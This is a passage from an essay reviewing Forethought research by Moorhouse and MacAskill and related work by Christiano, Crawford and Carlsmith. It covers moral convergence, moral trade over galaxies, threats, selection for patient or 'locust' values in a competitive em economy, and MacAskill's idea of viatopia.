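A moral realist can still hope that experience will lead to convergence. If goodness is a property of certain experiences, and having such an experience inclines people to believe that it is good, very different beings might reach the same belief without being persuaded by argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this idea. But the best experiences may be possible only for minds so unlike ours that most people could never have them and remain themselves.

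If realism is false, morality may come down to what each person would want after ideal reflection. That brings morality much closer to what people already want, but makes them less likely to agree. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to settle which of a vast range of possible experiences was best, and what sort of brain or computer produced it most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open choices free parameters. The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give first intuitions and how far from their present values people are willing to go. Shared human preferences are far too vague to settle all these choices.

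Some readers objected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this confidence to that of a six-year-old who is sure of staying best friends with a classmate forever, since reflection may change both people beyond recognition. The objection still has some force, because wanting others to get their way requires much less agreement than sharing a complete theory of value. But the outcome would then depend on how people with different aims compromise over resources.

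Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humans would eventually agree with each other but not with AIs or aliens. They find it more plausible that almost nobody would converge, and also more plausible that many kinds of being would. Anything strong enough to bring reflective humans to agreement, such as the force of the arguments, would probably work on other minds too. If so, we can infer less about a descendant civilization's eventual values from whether it is human or artificial than most people suppose.

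Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against trying to gain as much power as possible, which might seem the best plan to somebody who expects no convergence at all. They say a person with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold would still improve the future by only about one part in a million. They think people can achieve more by working on survival or flourishing in the scenario where many beings converge.

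### Trading galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in partial AM-convergence, in which only a minority reaches the correct view and acts on it. The minority could be as small as one in a million, weighted by power, or about 8,000 people today. It would gain other people's cooperation through moral trade, in which at least one side gives something up because the exchange makes the world better by its own moral view. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie not littering, and both will think the world has improved.

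The gains could be enormous on a cosmic scale. Suppose a common-sense utopia would satisfy most people almost completely, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the remaining galaxies to the utilitarians. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, the utilitarians would give up one 20-billionth of the total, and the majority would give up galaxies it had little use for. Both groups would get almost the best future they could imagine. Superintelligence could help by making contracts unbreakable and by finding and negotiating deals with very little effort.

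This works because the majority wants only a limited amount of resources. Two groups with linear preferences have no galaxies to spare, since each group loses a full galaxy's worth of value for every galaxy it gives up. Both can gain if they find a use of resources that serves both aims, such as a society of beings who are very blissful and very wise. But if each group's ideal is highly specific, any mixture will probably be poor by both standards. Similar values can even make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, either of them can probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than they can with each other.

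Linear preferences are unusual today, but great wealth could make them common. Once people have enough of the things that quickly lose their appeal, they will spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they can keep wanting more of. That might be doing good, but it might also be collecting galaxies or making blissful copies of themselves. Wealth has not made today's billionaires overwhelmingly generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5 percent return.

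How much the supporters of a correct linear view could achieve would then depend mainly on how many resources they started with. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 1 in *N* people has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up roughly 10 in *N* of the people with linear preferences of any kind. If *N* is 1,000, altruists are 0.1 percent of the population and 1 percent of those with linear preferences. Suppose everyone has equal power, people who want only limited resources trade away nearly all the distant galaxies, and the linear groups divide these galaxies in proportion to their numbers. The altruists then get about 1 percent of the galaxies, so by a linear standard the future achieves about 1 percent of its potential. For the altruists to get half, about one person in 20 would have to be altruistic, and all of them would have to agree on the correct view.

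### Threats, monopolies and bans

People who can make unbreakable contracts can probably also make credible threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Those who hold the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

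Suppose people carry out some threats, using 1 percent of all resources to produce the worst things they can. If goods and bads weigh equally, the other 99 percent produces 99 points of value and the threats subtract 1, leaving 98 out of a possible 100. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the threats subtract 100 points, leaving a total of -1, slightly worse than nothing.

In his 2022 book, MacAskill drew hope from the fact that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this, but reply that harming is much easier than helping. Almost any driver could kill many people by steering into a crowd, but couldn't save as many on an ordinary day. Extortion is an example of what worries them, since Alice might threaten to hurt animals to get Bob's resources, even though she has no wish to hurt them for its own sake.

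Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people carry out even a modest number of threats, a mostly-great future is likely only on moral views that set a limit on value, subtract bads from goods before applying the limit, and don't give bads much extra weight. If society could prevent such threats, trade could also produce a mostly-great future on the other views that limit value, though not on linear views. But they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and they say they have not studied the subject closely.

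Trade also needs many parties, because if a few people hold all the power, the correct view is less likely to have any supporters among them. Majority rule is risky too, since a majority may ban something it hardly values but a minority values enormously. For example, most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which some people value highly and which arguably do little social harm. Trade would also fail if an early lock-in had closed off the best options, or if competition shaped the future and left nobody able to choose it.

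The timing of a bargain also matters. People who are not yet rich might settle for goods that satisfy them quickly, but may want galaxies once they have those. They also don't know what they would value after reflection, so they might now accept a fair procedure that they would later reject. This complicates MacAskill's long reflection, which puts off irreversible decisions. An early agreement on how to divide resources that left their use open would partly solve this, but it would still make one important decision before the reflection began.

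### How much could anyone change?

In his 2022 book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade first raised his estimate to about 10 percent, and closer analysis then lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent. The estimate is a judgement, and he and Moorhouse don't derive it from a model. If Surviving is 80 percent, raising Flourishing from 1 to 10 percent reduces the ratio in the opening calculation from about 400 to 36.

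A low estimate could also mean that there is little anyone can do. If someone gives humanity a 10 percent chance of flourishing, the outcome may really be open, or that person may be 90 percent sure that failure is inevitable and 10 percent sure that success is. Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato model the difference in *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, where flourishing means reaching a mostly-great future after surviving. They assume that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, α. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) When the underlying chance is *p*, the effort then raises it by about α*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 percent and close to zero near either extreme. For someone unsure of *p*, the expected gain is

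α × [average *p* × (1 − average *p*) − variance of *p*]

If *p* is certainly 10 percent, the gain is 0.09α. If there is a 90 percent chance that *p* is 0 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1, the average is still 10 percent, but the variance is also 0.09, so the gain disappears.

Moorhouse's own distribution is less extreme. He puts most of the weight near zero, about 10 percent on middling chances, and a little near certainty. This reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60 percent. The reduction for survival is smaller, because people know more about the risks. Nuclear near-misses, for example, suggest that survival isn't guaranteed. These adjustments make work on survival look about twice as good, relative to work on flourishing, as it did before.

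The model can also be applied to the 2025 figures if Flourishing is treated as a probability. If a unit of effort has the same α for both goals, and uncertainty about *p* is left out, effort on flourishing is worth 4.5 times as much as effort on survival. This is far less than the ratio of 36 for solving each problem completely, and Moorhouse's correction would reduce it to a little over 2. The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal α, and nobody knows how much control people have over either outcome. Moorhouse is cautious about drawing big conclusions from such abstract categories, and thinks people should pay most attention to how promising particular interventions are.

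## Work of 2025 and 2026: would a future shaped by competition be good?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's low estimate covers all possible futures, including those that nobody chooses. They haven't assessed an em economy in particular. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists evolutionary forces as one of several "blockers", obstacles that could keep people from a great future even if nearly all of them shared the right moral view and wanted to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't go on to assess how good a future shaped by those forces would be, so any answer must be inferred from what they and others say about related questions, such as whether competition rewards good values and whether a great future could come about by accident.

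### Does selection favour patient altruists?

Competition might favour good values because it rewards patience. Suppose two families each own a million dollars and earn 5 percent a year. One spends 4 percent of its wealth every year and the other spends 1 percent. After a century the thriftier family is about 19 times as rich as the other. People who care about future generations have a reason to save that selfish people lack, and they may have more children for the same reason. Eventually altruists could control most of the world's wealth without persuading or forcing anyone.

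The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an argument of this kind in 2013. He wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience," and inferred that the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then. He thought these people's values were only modestly worse than his own, and concluded that the future would probably be good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the idea under the heading "long views win", but do not find it very reassuring. A patient person may be selfish, or may be saving to advance a mistaken ideology. It might even be correct to give the future less weight, in which case selection would favour the wrong view. Selection also takes time, and if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions last, patient savers will not have had long enough to get rich.

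Neither author discusses an em economy, which would change both sides of this argument. Selection would work much faster because ems multiply quickly. But an em on a subsistence wage has nothing to save, so patience would help whoever owned the hardware, while selection among the workers would still reward output.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes all of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale, hosts the paper. Crawford uses the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how strategies spread through a population:

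d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is a group's share of the population, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and *f̄* is the population's average rate. A group's share grows if it spreads faster than average. Suppose people with good long-term values start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else is short-sighted and spreads at a rate of 1. The first group reaches about 10 percent after five rounds and 60 percent after ten, and eventually approaches 100 percent. If its rate were only 1.1, reaching each of these shares would take five times as long.

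That model easily produces Christiano's conclusion, but it leaves out fanatics, who also care intensely about the long run. Crawford adds a fanatical group that starts at 0.2 percent of the population and spreads at a rate of 1.8. With this group included, the share of people with good values peaks at just over 20 percent, when fanatics make up about half the population, and then declines towards zero.

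Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep up such a rate forever. In another run of the model, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2. Each spreads at 0.8 the rest of the time, so its average rate is 0.92. People with good values spread steadily at 1.5 and win, even though some fanatical group is always spreading faster than they are.

A group's influence depends on more than its size, and Crawford sees arguments on both sides about whether people with good values would have the advantage. Fanatics reason badly and refuse to compromise, but they are also readier to seize power and silence opponents. People with good values may hesitate to do anything drastic because they know how much they could get wrong. People who care only about the next few years don't have this worry, and may reshape institutions for centuries while pursuing a short-term aim. Even if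 people with good values gained sole control, they might fail to give their AI systems those values, or might later reject the values themselves.

Crawford made up the growth rates, so the model can't be used to predict the future, and he concludes only that nobody has a principled way to say how likely a good future is. But he shows that Christiano's argument works only if good values outgrow every other patient set of values over the long run, and patience alone doesn't give them that advantage. Moorhouse, who comments online as finm, similarly worries that bad moral views might spread better than good ones through persuasion, even among people with access to excellent abstract reasoning.

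### Good outcomes that nobody aims at

The winners' values would matter less if a great future could come about as a by-product of other aims. Forethought's essay compares this to a ship whose crew don't care about reaching the island but do their jobs for the pay. Adam Smith made the same point about the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who feed other people out of self-interest. Hardly anyone in history has tried to make the whole world rich, yet it is far richer than it was a few centuries ago.

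Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest would go on to produce a near-best future. It's easy to see why money is useful, but people may not recognise or want what is ultimately good for them. Even if pleasure is all that matters, people might refuse, perhaps reasonably, to turn themselves into machines for producing it. Self-interest also gives nobody a reason to create happy people who would do nothing for their creator, and it can give people a reason to create digital servants whose lives are poor or even bad. A self-interested world could be vastly better than ours and still have only a small fraction of its potential value.

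They have similar doubts about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Whatever people want, they will probably gather knowledge and build impressive machines to get it. If knowledge and engineering are good in themselves, this will make the future better. But someone who wants books in order to be well-read will end up with far fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. And if the most valuable things have no practical use, people who don't value them may produce none.

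By the same reasoning, an em economy would accumulate a great deal of science and technology, because they are profitable. It would have no commercial reason to pursue knowledge that had no practical use, and an employer choosing between two equally productive ems would have no reason to prefer the one that enjoyed its life. The result might be good in absolute terms, but nothing in the process would push the economy towards the best use of its resources.

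The essay also contains the best counterexample to this reasoning. Only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes of a given size produce working wings, yet flight evolved more than once. Competition can therefore produce a very rare outcome without anyone aiming for it. Flight evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and many birds on islands without predators lost it when it no longer did. The example would carry over only if the morally best way of using resources were also among the most competitive, and remained so. Moorhouse and MacAskill give no reason to expect this, and in 2022 MacAskill argued that bad attitudes can spread just as well as good ones.

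Flight is also an easier target in one respect, since sparrows, bats and dragonflies all achieve it with very different wings. A mostly-great future has to achieve at least half the value of the best feasible one, and on many moral views that is more like requiring evolution to produce something close to the best possible wing.

### Locust values

In July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk in San Francisco about whether good values can survive competition. He first distinguishes work from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard does the work, but the parents' care directs it. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job. But human values could still compete if capable AI systems worked on their behalf.

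Carlsmith also separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is waste, as in an arms race, where both sides would gain from a reliable agreement to keep smaller arsenals. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. The second, harder problem is that good values may be at a disadvantage even when nobody is wasting anything by their own standards.

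The usual reply to that problem is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. For example, a utilitarian and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would gather resources, defend themselves and invest in the same ways. They would differ only at the end, when the machine makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes happy beings, so neither would have an advantage before then.

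Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with locust values. Suppose burning an entire galaxy lets a traveller reach the next one 1 percent sooner. A utilitarian who copies the locusts by burning galaxies destroys what it hoped to use, and so does a paperclip maker. The locusts lose nothing, because they want to burn galaxies. Nobody can bargain with them for a slower race either, because they don't want one.

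The assumption can fail in more ordinary ways. An agent that refuses to lie or to exploit others will lose some contests to one that does both. Agents who want to protect frail biological humans have a weakness their enemies lack. Competitors who don't care what their descendants value can skip the effort of keeping those values stable, and an agent that never stops to ask whether its strategy is cruel can move faster than one that does. Carlsmith concedes, however, that he gets to choose the opponent. It would be surprising if agents with good values could match every possible rival, but the rival that beats them may never appear.

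Another difficulty with copying the winners and spending later, especially for ems, is that the time to spend may never come. If competition never ends, an em that works hard in order to enjoy itself afterwards has to keep postponing the enjoyment, and it may lose to one that has come to love work for its own sake. Carlsmith describes a general pressure towards agents that value for their own sake things that were once only means. One can infer from his argument that an em economy could drift towards locust values even if nobody designed ems to have them. The inference fails if defense-dominance lets patient agents keep what they have gained.

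One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage over attackers in space, and so expected that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about how war in space would go.

He thinks a locust world might have some value. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and keep becoming more intelligent, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Strategies might also keep changing, as they do in an ecosystem, so the world wouldn't necessarily fill with copies of one thing. He is less hopeful about kindness, because competition gives nobody much reason to be kind to the weak, and he thinks such a world might contain a lot of suffering. He thinks it is likely enough to be terrible that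 people should restrain at least this sort of competition.

That could mean banning the creation of agents with locust values, or limiting reproduction, settlement and weapons. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening and compares them to Cronus eating his children to stop them from overthrowing him. His conclusion is closer to MacAskill's than to Hanson's, but he takes Hanson's fear of central control seriously.

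Locusts also complicate MacAskill's case for preserving many moral views. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many different people should hold power if the aim is a near-best future. In a model it credits to MacAskill, most people are satisfied with a good life near home. Distant resources go to "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings, and to "rivals", who want those resources for an incompatible purpose. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share, B/(B + R), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

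If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, 100 powerholders will probably include neither, and the expected value is about 1 percent of the maximum. With 10,000 powerholders it is about 43 percent, and with more it levels off at 50 percent. If one person in 100,000 is also a "destroyer", such as a locust, who can ruin everything alone, the expected value with 10,000 powerholders falls only slightly, to about 39 percent. But a million powerholders would almost certainly include a destroyer, so the expected value would be close to zero. The article treats this as a lesser worry, on the grounds that anyone is rather unlikely to be able to do so much damage alone.

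The model assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen people do. An em economy could have billions of inhabitants and still not meet this assumption, because a billion copies of one worker add about as much moral diversity as the original did. This lack of diversity would matter even more if diversity is valuable in itself, which is the core idea of MacAskill's "saturation view", a theory of how to value whole populations. He set it out in an article that Forethought's *William MacAskill* page dates to April 2026. On such a theory, a future full of near-copies would lose value even if they were all happy.

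### Human, artificial or alien descendants

Some people would object to an em economy, or to a civilization of AI systems, simply because the inhabitants weren't human. They may believe that under good conditions humans would generally reach the correct moral view, while AIs and aliens would reach other views. For the reasons already given, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more plausible that either almost nobody would converge on the correct view or a fairly large share of humans, AIs and aliens would.

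Forethought's essay also points out that anyone who draws a line around humanity could just as well draw it around a nation or a religion. A defender of the line around humanity could answer that humans share a kind of brain, which might settle some questions about which experiences are best. But ems would start with the same kind of brain, so this reply doesn't exclude them, at least until selection or editing has changed them.

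All three hypotheses are about good conditions, which unrestrained competition does not provide. A civilization of AIs with the time and the wish to reflect might reach the correct view if convergence is broad, while humans who had to stop reflecting to keep up with their rivals might not. It follows that what our descendants are made of matters less than whether competition leaves them able to reflect and to act on the results, though Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw this conclusion.

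Moorhouse returned to the subject in April 2026, when Tremlett (2026) invited readers to question him in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. A reader named James argued that if people redesign themselves and their descendants, and evolutionary pressure selects their beliefs, the future should be about neutral in expectation. Moorhouse replied by distinguishing two attitudes to such changes. On "humanity forever" views, a great future carries on our values in many particular ways. A future run by AI successors might seem empty on these views, even if the AIs reflected carefully and did nothing that offended us. On other views, a great future has to be radically different from the present, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Moorhouse cited the writer Dan Faggella's "worthy successor" idea as an example.

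He didn't endorse either side. Both want to avoid an obvious catastrophe from AI. He thought they might disagree deeply about what should come next, but might also be able to trade. Neither attitude gives much support to letting competition decide the future. Someone who wants humanity to last has no reason to welcome whatever outcompetes it, and a successor is not worthy just because it won.

Moorhouse also told James that a person could coherently stay optimistic about very different descendants. Such a person might trust whatever guides the future to find out what is valuable, or to imitate careful reflection on that person's own values. They might also want only a good life nearby and nothing repugnant elsewhere, or have values that take so few resources to satisfy that others would gladly satisfy them in a trade. He thought these positions were weaker than they first appear, but not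 hopeless. Competition directly undermines the first two, because it selects for success whether or not success is related to value. The other two could survive competition if the winners were willing to trade, which locusts would not be.

### Viatopia

In *Viatopia*, published by Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill gives that name to what he would aim for instead, a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers make for to see where to go next. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might be like.

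MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Past utopias look dystopian to us, and he expects ours would look abhorrent to wiser descendants. He also rejects the opposite policy of solving the most urgent problems one at a time. It has a better record, but it gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up for the sake of cures and wealth or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He warns that without a positive vision, society risks getting whatever emerges from markets and geopolitics, with little reason to think it would be close to the best.

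His provisional list for viatopia starts with things that would help a society whatever it wanted, such as abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and other negative-sum competition. To help the society steer toward a good future, he adds that a wide range of futures should stay possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win over time, and the arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

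An em economy could do very well on abundance and technology and still not be a viatopia by this standard, because nobody in it could steer its course. Of Carlsmith's two problems, the list deals better with the one in which every side would like to stop competing, because the ability to coordinate helps there. It doesn't help against locusts, who wouldn't want to stop, and meeting the demand for stability may require the sort of force that Carlsmith finds frightening.

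Moorhouse is less convinced that restraint needs a central authority. Writing again as finm, he points out that war destroys so much that even hostile neighbours usually do better by compromising, and that trade is already the main way society serves many different preferences at once. He would reserve voting and other central processes for cases where trade works badly, such as when the people who matter morally have no money. Ems at subsistence would be such a case, and the remedy he mentions, a potentially large redistribution of wealth, would apply to them.

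Keeping options open also takes time, and competition makes delay risky. In a November 2026 article in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Stefan Torges asks how long a long reflection would take. He argues that AI can greatly speed up learning facts, but that people also need practice and experience, over something like a human lifetime, to become people who hold new values. Reflection could be over in months only if people handed nearly all of it to AI systems, which would mean giving control of the future to versions of themselves separated from them by thousands of years of reflection. Torges expects those future selves to seem extremely alien, and doubts that deferring to them would obviously be right. A society that feared falling behind its rivals would still be under pressure to hand its reflection to AI.
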